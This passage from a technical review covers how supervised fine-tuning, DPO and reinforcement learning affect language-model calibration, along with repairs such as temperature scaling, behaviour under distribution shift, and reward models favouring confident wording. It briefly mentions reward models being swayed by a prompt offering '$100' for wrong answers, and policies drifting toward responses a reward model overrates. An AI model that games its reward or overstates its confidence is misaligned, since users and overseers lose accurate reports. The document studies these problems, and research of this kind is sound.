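Xiao, Hou and colleagues picked these models because their calibration was poor, so the sample is not representative. They chose Tulu over Meta's official Llama 3.1 partly because the official model was decently calibrated. Vicuna may not have been preference-tuned at all. The paper describes it as a product of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but the appendix mentions only fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared. If the appendix is right, Vicuna became overconfident without preference tuning.

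### The stage at which overconfidence appears

Xiao, Hou and colleagues also plotted Tulu's ECE after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and they attribute most of the damage to calibration to preference tuning. Other studies find that the damage starts before preference tuning. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured Olmo 2 after each training stage on TriviaQA, a trivia test with free-form answers, and found that every kind of post-training made calibration worse.

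*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for each stage of Tulu on 22,267 factual questions. An answer counts as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Errors among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
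| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The error rate doubled during supervised fine-tuning and rose by about another 50% during DPO. This trend is more informative than the level, because the geometric mean of the token probabilities overstates the probability of a whole answer. For example, three tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.86. Tulu's answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so changes in length don't explain the rise.

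Answers from Zephyr, the Mistral-based model, grew from about 3 tokens before tuning to more than 30 after DPO, which makes its counts of confident errors hard to compare. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured the entropy of the first token, which fell from 3.15 to 1.98 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.70 with DPO. But a model that starts every answer with "The" also has low first-token entropy, even if its probabilities are spread over many candidates for the fact that follows.

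Tuned models usually receive questions inside a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns and may add to their overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of the template from that of tuning on MMLU, using six pairs of pretrained and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The average ECE was 6.2% for the pretrained models, 19.3% for the tuned models without the template and 22.0% with it, so most of the increase came from the change in weights.

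Individual models differed widely from the averages. With the template, Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 10.9%, and Gemma 3 4B had 42.1%. Gemma's ECE was close to its error rate of 41.9%, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they pooled the probabilities of all four options, but pooling would roughly halve an ECE like Gemma's, so the results seem to describe only the top answer.

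### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours one response more strongly than people do:

π(y_w|x) / [π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)] > P(people prefer y_w to y_l)

A model's preference has collapsed if, for example, 80% of people prefer the first of two responses but the model generates it 99 times as often as the other. One proposal is that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

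DPO can produce collapse in this sense even when training reaches the optimum. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, any β below 1 causes collapse at that optimum, even though the preference probability is calibrated. Preference collapse therefore results partly from developers choosing small values of β.

The evidence that collapse on preference pairs causes overconfidence on exam questions is indirect. Fine-tuning on exam questions reduced the models' overconfidence in wrong answers, which is consistent with this explanation but also with others. A stronger test would measure collapse on preference pairs in many models and check whether the models with more collapse were also more overconfident on exam questions. Preference collapse can't explain the overconfidence that supervised fine-tuning had already caused in Tulu.

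### Three training methods on the same questions

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) came closer to a controlled comparison in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained the tuned version of Qwen3-4B for 1,600 steps with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO (a reinforcement-learning algorithm that here rewarded correct answers), using the same 35,000 examples each time.

They tested the models on seven tasks. For the four with fixed options, confidence was the probability the model gave its answer. For mathematics and trivia, the model wrote an answer and was then asked whether it was correct. Confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The last column of the table is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

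| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 16.3% | 80.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4% | 87.9% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5% | 80.9% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7% | 78.5% |

Average ECE fell with both GRPO and DPO in Xie and colleagues' experiments, although they write that both methods made confidence less reliable. The only thing that got worse was the ranking of answers by confidence, and only with DPO. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so it had less calibration left to lose.

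DPO raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, by 9.7 points and lowered the ECE by 8.2. When the model's answers after DPO were split into ten equal-sized groups, its average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of them, while accuracy in those nine ranged from 73% to 98%. More correct answers are enough to lower the ECE of a model this certain, so the lower ECE does not mean that the model had become more cautious.

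On trivia questions without supporting documents, the DPO model's confidence was too extreme in both directions. Its confidence, measured as the probability it gave to "Yes", was almost zero for the lowest 40% of its answers, yet 14% to 27% of the answers in each group within that range were right. A loss term that only lowered the model's confidence would make these answers worse calibrated.

The theory for preference pairs explains why the same labels can lead to such different probabilities. Suppose the answer to many similar questions is A in 80% of cases and B in 20%. Supervised fine-tuning applies cross-entropy to the answer itself, so its optimum gives A a probability of 0.80. DPO applies cross-entropy to the preference probability, and with β = 0.05, as in this experiment, its optimum raises the 4-to-1 odds to the 20th power. If the reference model is evenly split, A ends up about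 a trillion times as likely as B. A focal term with γ = 2 would reduce this ratio to about 30,000 to one, which still gives A a probability above 0.9999. Training may stop well short of either optimum, but the calculation suggests that a focal term of ordinary strength would do little for answer calibration at this β.

Extreme confidence also makes confidence thresholds less useful. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence in its answer is below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from only 25% to 31% with the original model, but from 2% to 84% with the supervised model, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the system searched.

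All three methods also included training on "is this answer correct?" questions like those in the test, so the results may not carry over to models without such training. DPO may still have been at a disadvantage because its mathematics and trivia pairs used an empty string as the rejected response. On these tasks, only the correctness questions taught the model to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. The ranking of methods can also depend on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that in models that reason before answering, supervised fine-tuning gave the most useful confidence partway through the reasoning, while reinforcement learning gave the most useful confidence after it ended.

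### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's judgement of an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. They put the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn, asked the model whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of "true". On MMLU, the six tuned models were on average 15.8 points more confident when the answer was in their own turn, and their ECE was 9.8 points higher. The confidence gap was wider when the models chose a verbal rating.

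Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted each of the four options separately, including options that the model would never have picked, so an answer was the model's "own" only because it appeared in the model's turn. Since only one option can be right, a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on how they asked for its confidence, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared in the model's turn and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's.

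GPT-5.2, the newest model in these studies, also showed the effect. Its confidence was 7.6 points higher and its ECE 7.7 points higher when the answer was in its own turn than when it was in the user's. For the six open models, moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the average ECE from 28.8% to 19.0%, about halfway to the pretrained models' 9.6%. Part of the overconfidence in self-evaluation therefore depends on the conversation's format, and developers can reduce it without training.

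### What differs besides the loss

These studies are good evidence that many tuned models are overconfident, and that the problem begins with supervised fine-tuning and grows during preference tuning. They cannot show whether the shape of the DPO loss is the cause, because each stage also involves new data, a different learning rate and more training, and DPO also requires choosing β.

Training length alone can have a large effect. Huang and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on a tuned Mistral model for ten passes through the data and measured its calibration on factual questions:

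| Passes through the data | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 28.2% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 42.9% | 41.0% |

The ECE rose by 12.8 points, although the loss was the same throughout. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, and this sum rose from about 76% to 84%. The other 4.7 points of the rise in ECE came from lost accuracy. A version of DPO with a cap on the reward margin had an ECE of 36.3% after ten passes, but its accuracy was 4.7 points higher than the uncapped version's, so its average confidence was no lower. After one pass, the two versions had almost the same ECE.

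The same paper's comparisons between finished models are less reliable. Tuning lowers Mistral's accuracy on these questions in one table but raises it in another. Because ECE depends on accuracy, the paper's claim that tuning multiplied ECE by up to 15 needs confirmation.

Developers' priorities may affect calibration as much as the choice of loss does. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training harms calibration because developers optimise accuracy and rarely measure calibration. If so, developers might get a better-calibrated model from ordinary DPO by tuning β and training length for low ECE.

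### Temperature scaling and further fine-tuning

Repairing a finished model is an alternative to adding a new loss term. The simplest repair is temperature scaling. Xiao, Hou and colleagues propose calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which trains the tuned model further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions.

The version of calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) used for the main results has no calibration term in its loss. It uses ordinary cross-entropy on the correct letter, because adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference. This loss directly trains the answer probability, which DPO does not constrain.

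*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the first paper, tested the same four models on a similar mix of questions. Each cell below gives the ECE in percent, first from Xiao, Hou and colleagues and then from Jin and colleagues. The later study's untreated figures come from a larger sample of questions than the others.

| Model | Untreated | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | CFT |
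|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 19.5 / 17.8 | 11.3 / 2.2 | 19.0 / 5.0 | 2.4 / 24.1 |
| Vicuna | 14.2 / 5.8 | 6.0 / 2.9 | 12.2 / 6.5 | 3.8 / 23.9 |
| Olmo 2 | 15.6 / 11.2 | 6.7 / 5.9 | 10.1 / 5.1 | 5.4 / 23.7 |
| Mistral | 20.1 / 33.5 | 8.0 / 5.6 | 18.7 / 19.0 | 6.5 / 24.5 |

In the first study, CFT reduced the ECE from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5% and beat temperature scaling on every model. In the second study, the ECE after CFT was about 24% on every model, which was higher than the untreated ECE for three of them.

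Overfitting likely explains the conflict. CFT raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points in the first study and by 5 to 12 in the second, so the second probably trained the models harder. Cross-entropy fine-tuning can make a model overconfident again once the model fits the individual labels, as it does with image classifiers. CFT therefore seems to work only with the right amount of training.

Even in the first study, CFT's lead over temperature scaling depends on how calibration is measured. With 14 bins instead of 10, temperature scaling was better on Olmo 2, and CFT's ECE on Tulu rose from 2.4% to 4.4%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues also computed a classwise ECE, which checks the probabilities of all four letters. Temperature scaling beat CFT on all four models by that measure, with 10 bins.

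CFT also changes the model's text, though not clearly for the worse. GPT-4 preferred the response from after CFT to the one from before it in 62% of cases for Olmo 2, 52% for Tulu, and 46% to 47% for Vicuna and Mistral.

The label smoothing in the table lowers the target probability of the correct letter during fine-tuning on exam questions. This does not test conservative DPO, but it is the most direct evidence here of how one of the three loss terms affects answer probabilities. Smoothing helped little in the first study. In the second, it nearly matched temperature scaling on Tulu and slightly beat it on Olmo 2, but it lowered average accuracy on five general benchmarks by 14 to 16 points. Jin and colleagues' method, which learns temperature-like adjustments during training, had a higher ECE than temperature scaling on all four models when training and test questions came from the same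 mix.

### When accuracy and calibration conflict

Xiao, Hou and colleagues propose a theory of when fine-tuning can restore calibration without lowering accuracy. They define a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Models below it are in the calibratable regime, and models above it are in the non-calibratable regime. If the threshold is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy could be perfectly calibrated, but one with 70% accuracy could not. They also prove that at either accuracy, some model has a classwise ECE of at most 20%, twice the 10-point distance to the threshold.

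The four tuned models were placed in the calibratable regime because CFT lowered their ECE and slightly raised their accuracy. To move the models beyond that regime, training was extended to the words of the questions as well as the answers, and a penalty for calibration error was added. Accuracy rose to 60% for Vicuna and 83–85% for the other three, and the ECE was between 4.7% and 9.9%.

A highly accurate model can still be well calibrated. A model that is right 83% of the time and reports 0.83 for every answer has a confidence ECE of zero, so the threshold for that measure cannot be below 83%. The regimes are better read as a description of what a particular kind of fine-tuning achieves than as a limit on models. Xiao, Hou and colleagues acknowledge that how to calculate the threshold for a given model is an open problem.

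The calibration penalty also helped less than the theory suggests. On Tulu, adding it at the chosen strength changed the ECE from 8.8% to 9.0% and lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 83.4%. Olmo 2 and Mistral also had almost the same ECE with and without it. It lowered the ECE substantially only on Vicuna, where accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. When the penalty was the only objective, all four models had an ECE of 1.3% or less, but their accuracy was close to random guessing.

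### Repairs that use the pretrained model

If tuning worsened a model's good calibration, developers can use the pretrained model to correct the tuned one. In BaseCal, the tuned model writes the answer, and developers take the confidence from the probabilities the pretrained model assigns to the same words, which requires no labelled answers. The table gives the ECE in percent, including results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

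| Tuned model and test | Own probabilities | Temperature scaling | Pretrained model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, TriviaQA | 17.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Olmo 2, TriviaQA | 21.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, Natural Questions | 45.3 | 4.6 | 24.6 |
| Olmo 2, Natural Questions | 44.0 | 7.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 25.7 | 22.6 | 3.9 |

The pretrained model's probabilities worked about as well as temperature scaling on TriviaQA but removed only about half of the error on Natural Questions. On MMLU with Qwen2.5, temperature scaling left an ECE of 22.6%, probably because the temperature was a poor fit. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) introduced a method that chooses a single temperature by matching the tuned model's probabilities to the pretrained model's. When Tan and colleagues applied it to the same case, the ECE was 7.0%, so a much better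 temperature existed. The results for Tulu also suggest a poor fit, since temperature scaling left an ECE of 11.3% in one study and 2.2% in the other.

A well-fitted temperature is therefore hard for a new preference-tuning loss to beat on calibration. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling left an ECE of 2% to 6% on familiar kinds of questions, without changing any answers. A loss term could still be worth adding if it helped the model separate right answers from wrong ones, which temperature scaling does little to improve. Supervised fine-tuning already improved this separation in Xie and colleagues' experiment, while DPO made it slightly worse.

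## Tests under distribution shift

Few methods calibrate a model better than temperature scaling when the test questions resemble the data used to fit the temperature. But users bring new topics, languages and kinds of text, for which the best temperature may be very different. Focal loss and label smoothing can fail in the same way, because developers usually choose how strongly to apply them using familiar data too.

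### Why a correction stops fitting

Suppose a two-class model reports a confidence of 0.97 on every familiar input and is right 90% of the time. The logits of 0.97 and 0.90 are 3.48 and 2.20, so a temperature of 3.48/2.20 = 1.58 calibrates the model on these inputs. On new data, its accuracy drops to 60%, but its uncorrected confidence drops only to 0.93. The same temperature lowers that confidence to 0.84, which is still 24 points above the accuracy. Calibrating the model on the new data would require a temperature of 6.4.

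| Temperature | Confidence on familiar data (accuracy 0.90) | Confidence on new data (accuracy 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 1.58 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 2.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 6.4 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

A temperature of 2.75 has about the same effect as training with focal loss at γ = 2, according to Komisarenko and Kull's line. That temperature leaves the model 12 points underconfident on familiar data and 12 points overconfident on new data. No single temperature calibrates the model on both datasets, because accuracy differs by 30 points between them and confidence by only a few. To stay calibrated on both, the model would have to be much less confident on the new data than on the familiar data.

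### Recognising unfamiliar images

Mukhoti and colleagues claimed early on that focal loss helps under distribution shift. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and checked whether their predictions had higher entropy on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The unfamiliar images were either house numbers from SVHN or CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy noise, taken from CIFAR-10-C, a collection of corrupted images. The table gives the chance, in percent, that the prediction for a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has higher entropy than the prediction for a randomly chosen familiar one.

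| Unfamiliar images and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Brier loss | Focal, γ = 3 | Focal, varying γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-110 | 61.7 | 68.7 | 94.8 | 96.7 | 90.8 |
| SVHN, Wide-ResNet | 96.8 | 84.6 | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-110 | 77.5 | 72.2 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, Wide-ResNet | 81.1 | 71.1 | 85.0 | 82.2 | 87.1 |

Focal loss had the best result in all four rows, and label smoothing was worse than cross-entropy in three of them. Temperature scaling changed these results by less than 2.5 points.

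This test measures how well confidence distinguishes new inputs from familiar ones, not how well it is calibrated. In the example above, confidence at a temperature of 1.58 is 0.90 on every familiar input and 0.84 on every new one. That separates the two groups perfectly, yet the model is 24 points overconfident on the new data. Calibration is not a sensible goal on SVHN, because its house numbers belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes and every prediction is therefore wrong.

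### The 2025 comparison on realistic shifts

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks and measured their calibration directly on images that differed from the training data in realistic ways. In the four medical tasks, the test images were mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and chest X-rays and eye photographs from other places. The other four tasks involved wild animals at new camera locations, new subtypes of familiar classes (two datasets), and drawings and paintings in place of photographs.

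The tests compared cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, and a combination of the last two. Entropy regularisation subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from cross-entropy. The strengths of the smoothing and entropy terms were the same for every task, because developers can't tune them on a shift they haven't yet seen.

Without any correction after training, the combination had the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks, so focal loss was best in at most one. On the two datasets with new subtypes, the combination's ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither of its two parts consistently matched it when used alone. Accuracy was similar across all five losses.

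After a correction such as temperature scaling, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy, and for nearly all the correction methods the differences between losses were not statistically significant. The data used to fit the correction mattered more. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, and gave each one a label spread evenly over all classes. With about one texture for every ten familiar images, ordinary temperature scaling worked at least as well under shift as a more complex method designed for shift. Adding the textures helped even on medical images.

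A property of the loss probably explains much of the gain. Cross-entropy on an evenly spread label is lowest when every class gets the same probability, so the texture images can only raise a single temperature. This lowers confidence on all inputs, including familiar ones. In five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on familiar images, as in the numerical example.

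Their practical advice depends on what the developer can do:

| Situation | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Choosing a starting point | Fine-tune a large pretrained model instead of training from scratch |
| One model, with a correction after training | Use any of the losses, and add unrelated images when fitting the temperature |
| One model, with no correction | Combine label smoothing and entropy regularisation |
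| Averaging several models | Fit a temperature to each model before averaging, without unrelated images |

The first recommendation is the most relevant to preference tuning, which also starts from a pretrained model. Fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated under shift whatever the loss or correction, and a comparison of network sizes indicated that this was due to pretraining rather than size. The ranking of losses was less clear for fine-tuned classifiers. Without correction, the combined loss was best under shift in six of the eight tasks.

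### Focal variants as baselines

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures for focal loss. "Target-agnostic" means that training uses no information about the shifted data. Noise and camera changes mostly affect fine detail, so the paper's method, FGR, removes it from some training images. FGR trains with dual focal loss and removes the part of any update that would worsen calibration on the unfiltered images.

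The baselines include focal loss with the varying-γ rule and ordinary dual focal loss. The table gives the ECE in percent on shifted images, before and after temperature scaling on familiar data. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals, iWildCam contains animal photographs, FMoW contains satellite images, and Office-Home contains images of everyday objects in different visual styles.

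| Shifted data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal, varying γ | Dual focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23.5 → 17.2 | 16.4 → 18.4 | 13.6 → 15.0 | 16.2 → 15.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 41.2 → 13.3 | 19.5 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 10.0 | 10.0 → 8.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 25.8 → 36.2 | 16.1 → 16.1 | 15.4 → 47.6 | 13.1 → 16.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 12.2 → 6.2 | 8.3 → 7.6 | 6.3 → 3.7 | 2.7 → 2.1 |
| iWildCam | 15.0 → 3.6 | 8.6 → 6.0 | 7.8 → 7.7 | 7.0 → 3.6 |
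| FMoW | 41.9 → 5.7 | 33.6 → 6.9 | 28.7 → 4.1 | 26.6 → 4.3 |
| Office-Home | 36.5 → 15.1 | not tested | 22.9 → 17.0 | 22.9 → 14.5 |

Before scaling, focal loss with the varying-γ rule and dual focal loss both beat cross-entropy on all seven datasets. After scaling, the varying-γ rule was better than cross-entropy on four datasets and worse on three, while dual focal loss was at least slightly better on all seven. Label smoothing was worse than cross-entropy after scaling on five of the six datasets where Zhang and colleagues tested it. FGR usually improved on dual focal loss, with an ECE before scaling of 9.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 20.4% on Office-Home.

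The problem in the numerical example also occurs in real data, on Office-Home. Temperature scaling reduced the cross-entropy network's ECE to 3.1% on familiar images, but with the same temperature its ECE was 15.1% on shifted images, where accuracy fell from 63% to 34%.

On Tiny-ImageNet-C, temperature scaling made calibration much worse for the network trained with the varying-γ rule. The network classified 22% of the shifted images correctly. If it was overconfident throughout, scaling raised its average confidence from about 38% to 70%. Raising confidence requires a temperature below 1, which would suit a network that is underconfident on unshifted images. Focal loss makes such underconfidence more likely. This lower confidence can reduce overconfidence under shift, but fitting a temperature afterwards can reverse that benefit.

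Camelyon17 most resembles a preference pair because it has only two classes. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned three pretrained vision transformers on it. Without temperature scaling, dual focal loss lowered the ECE on slides from the new hospital from 16–18% to 9–12%. But accuracy on those slides fell by 9 points for one transformer and 7 for another, and rose by 4 for the third. The ECE on familiar slides got worse for two of the three.

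### Reward models on unfamiliar text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model that scores English summaries. They translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The last column adds the ECE to the accuracy, which again assumes the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

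| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 87% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 86% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84% |

Translating the responses made the model less accurate but hardly less confident. Translating the prompts did little harm, perhaps because both responses share the prompt, so much of its effect on their scores cancels in the reward margin.

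Most of the model's overconfidence on translated responses was already present on the English summaries. By a rough calculation from the averages, a temperature of about 2 would calibrate the model on English summaries and lower its confidence on translated responses to 71%. The gap between confidence and accuracy on the translated responses would then shrink from 20 points to 6. A temperature fitted on familiar data can therefore still help when accuracy falls only a little.

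LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses at random. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence and calibration got worse. With many changes, confidence fell far enough that the model was better calibrated than on ordinary summaries. This improvement doesn't show that the model is useful, because heavily scrambled summaries may no longer differ in quality, and a model can then get a low ECE by reporting 0.5 every time. These experiments cover only one reward model, built on DeBERTa, a much smaller and older transformer than those used in current reward models.

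A shift in what the responses try to exploit can harm a reward model more than a shift to a new language. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) describes 69 shifts for LLaMA reward models. The models performed well under many extreme changes of subject, but often failed when a prompt offered them "$100" for answering incorrectly. Even the better training methods performed close to or worse than random guessing on 6 of 15 shifts. Temperature scaling cannot calibrate a model that is right less than half the time, say 40%, because its confidence in the response it ranks higher is at least 50% at any temperature.

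The evidence on newer reward models is more encouraging. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, most of them by averaging several predictions. It trained the models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, whose prompts come from other sources, though it does not present this as a shift test. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an ECE below 0.1. Shen and colleagues' Llama 2 chat model had an ECE of 0.183 with the same training and test datasets. Both studies used cross-entropy. One likely reason for the difference is that *RewardUQ* considered only settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, though the models differed too.

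### Harder problems

Process reward models score the individual steps of a solution, and developers often read the score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested one on MATH500, a set of competition problems similar to its training data, and on the harder AIME exams. The table gives its ECE in percent on solutions written by four of the language models they used.

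| Model writing the solutions | MATH500 | AIME | AIME after fine-tuning the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 27.9 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 23.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 9.8 | 35.5 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 11.0 | 50.8 | 6.9 |

Temperature scaling and two other standard corrections typically failed on AIME. Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned the scorer's last layer on 500 familiar questions, using many sampled continuations to estimate each step's true chance of success. This correction can depend on the problem and the step, so it can lower confidence on hard problems without lowering it on easy ones. The AIME results probably overstate its benefit, because the models solved only 0.4% to 14% of these problems in one attempt, and a scorer that gave every hard problem a low probability would do well. In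 *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), which uses the same scorer and tests, a different learned correction also lowered the error in most cases.

When developers use the score to decide how many solutions to generate, this kind of overconfidence leads them to generate too few. For a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, they need two attempts if each succeeds 90% of the time, but 44 if each succeeds 10% of the time.

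### The shift that preference tuning creates

Reinforcement learning causes a distribution shift of its own. Developers normally train the reward model on responses from the starting language model, and reinforcement learning then changes what the language model writes. If the reward model scores some poor responses too highly, training makes those responses more common, which shifts the distribution towards responses that the reward model misjudges.

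Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that more labels of the old kind may not solve this. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly has to compromise, and the best compromise for the starting model's responses generally isn't the best one for the current model's. They therefore retrain the reward model on the same pairs at intervals, multiplying the loss for each pair by

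weight = [π_now(y_w|x) × π_now(y_l|x)] / [π_start(y_w|x) × π_start(y_l|x)]

Importance weighting gives more weight to pairs that the current model is more likely to write than the earlier model was. These weights can become extreme. If the log-probability of each token in a pair of 300-token responses rises by only 0.02 nats, the pair's weight is e^12, or about 160,000. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 makes them less extreme, but then they only partly correct for the shift.

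In tests on summaries and chatbot replies, the method produced better language models than standard PPO or DPO. It should also help calibration, because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule and a network can rescale its own rewards. A reward model that minimised the weighted loss would therefore need no further temperature scaling on the current language model's responses. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another way to adapt the reward model during PPO, which sped up training and led to higher true rewards.

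In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured a judge's calibration as the model it evaluated changed during training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, with a 27-billion-parameter judge estimating whether each answer was correct. Before training, they fitted a scale and an offset for the judge's logit on 1,024 labelled responses from other models, then kept both fixed. Over 25,600 responses from 100 training steps, the judge's ECE was 0.074. A second judge, which had the same underlying model and the same kind of correction but used ordinary next-token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.141.

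A simple correction held up fairly well for this short run but did worse when the problems became harder. On problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge's average predicted probability of correctness was 0.28, but 17% of the answers were correct. In this experiment, the change in difficulty seems to have hurt calibration more than changes in the language model did. The judge belongs to the researchers' company, and it predicts correctness, which is easier to check than preference.

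Focal loss might reduce the shift, since a focal reward model, like a larger β, keeps the language model closer to its starting point and so to responses like those the reward model was trained on. Label smoothing restrains the highest rewards most, so it might be more useful if those rewards are the most likely to be wrong. Both ideas follow from the formulas for the optimum, but testing them would require scoring the reward model on the current language model's responses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends that developers watch for responses with unusually high rewards but little independent support.

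### How far the image results carry over

The loss terms in these shift tests differ by setting:

| Setting | Losses with calibration measured under shift |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Cross-entropy, focal loss, dual focal loss, label smoothing, entropy regularisation |
| Reward models | Cross-entropy |
| DPO-tuned models | Ordinary DPO loss, for preference probabilities only |

The DPO result comes from *RewardUQ*, where one method applies random dropout to a DPO-tuned model and averages the implicit rewards. Abas and colleagues' noise test of TUR-DPO changed the training labels, so it is not evidence about new kinds of questions. Claims that a focal term or label smoothing keeps a reward model or DPO-tuned model calibrated on unfamiliar text therefore rest on tests with images. None of these tests covers Poly-1 loss.

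DPO also has a source of error that image classifiers lack. Its margin sums small changes over every token, including changes unrelated to quality. Suppose tuning has raised the log-probability of text in a certain style by 0.05 nats per token. If only one of two equally good 300-token responses has that style, the log-ratio difference is 15 nats. With β = 0.1, the probability that this response is preferred is then 0.82 instead of 0.50. A focal term that shrank this margin would also shrink the margins that reflect real differences in quality.

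For reward models, the counterpart of the texture images would be pairs of meaningless responses with a target of 0.5, added when fitting the temperature. Such pairs would hardly change the temperature of LeVine and colleagues' reward model, because it already had little confidence on heavily scrambled text. It was most overconfident on fluent translations and lightly altered text. Developers would probably learn more from labelled pairs in a few new languages or subjects, which would also show whether one temperature works for all of them.

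## Evidence on refusal and stated uncertainty

Chatbot users see the text a model writes but rarely its answer probabilities. That text may include a statement of how sure the model is, a refusal, or an admission that it doesn't know. Preference tuning affects all three directly, because annotators and reward models evaluate the text that contains them.

Stated confidence is often badly calibrated. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six open models to state their confidence as a percentage, the average ECE was 39% for the pretrained versions and 61% for the tuned versions with a chat template. These figures are high partly because the models rated every option, right or wrong. A model that replied "86%" every time would also have an ECE of 61%.

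### Reward models favour confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced part of the problem to reward models. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench and added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then appended a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each response and compared the rewards. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each reward model gave the high-confidence version the higher reward. Tulu 2 is a DPO-tuned model, so its rewards are implicit.

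| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred over rejected response, no numbers | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| High over low number, same preferred response | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| High over low number, same rejected response | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Rejected response with high number over preferred response with low number | 59% | 52% | 36% |

Rejected responses are the better test of bias, because high confidence in a good response may be justified. All 15 reward models in the study also rewarded high confidence scores more than low ones on rejected responses. But a rejected response is not always wrong. One gives sensible advice on cleaning a car, and a low confidence score would not clearly suit it.

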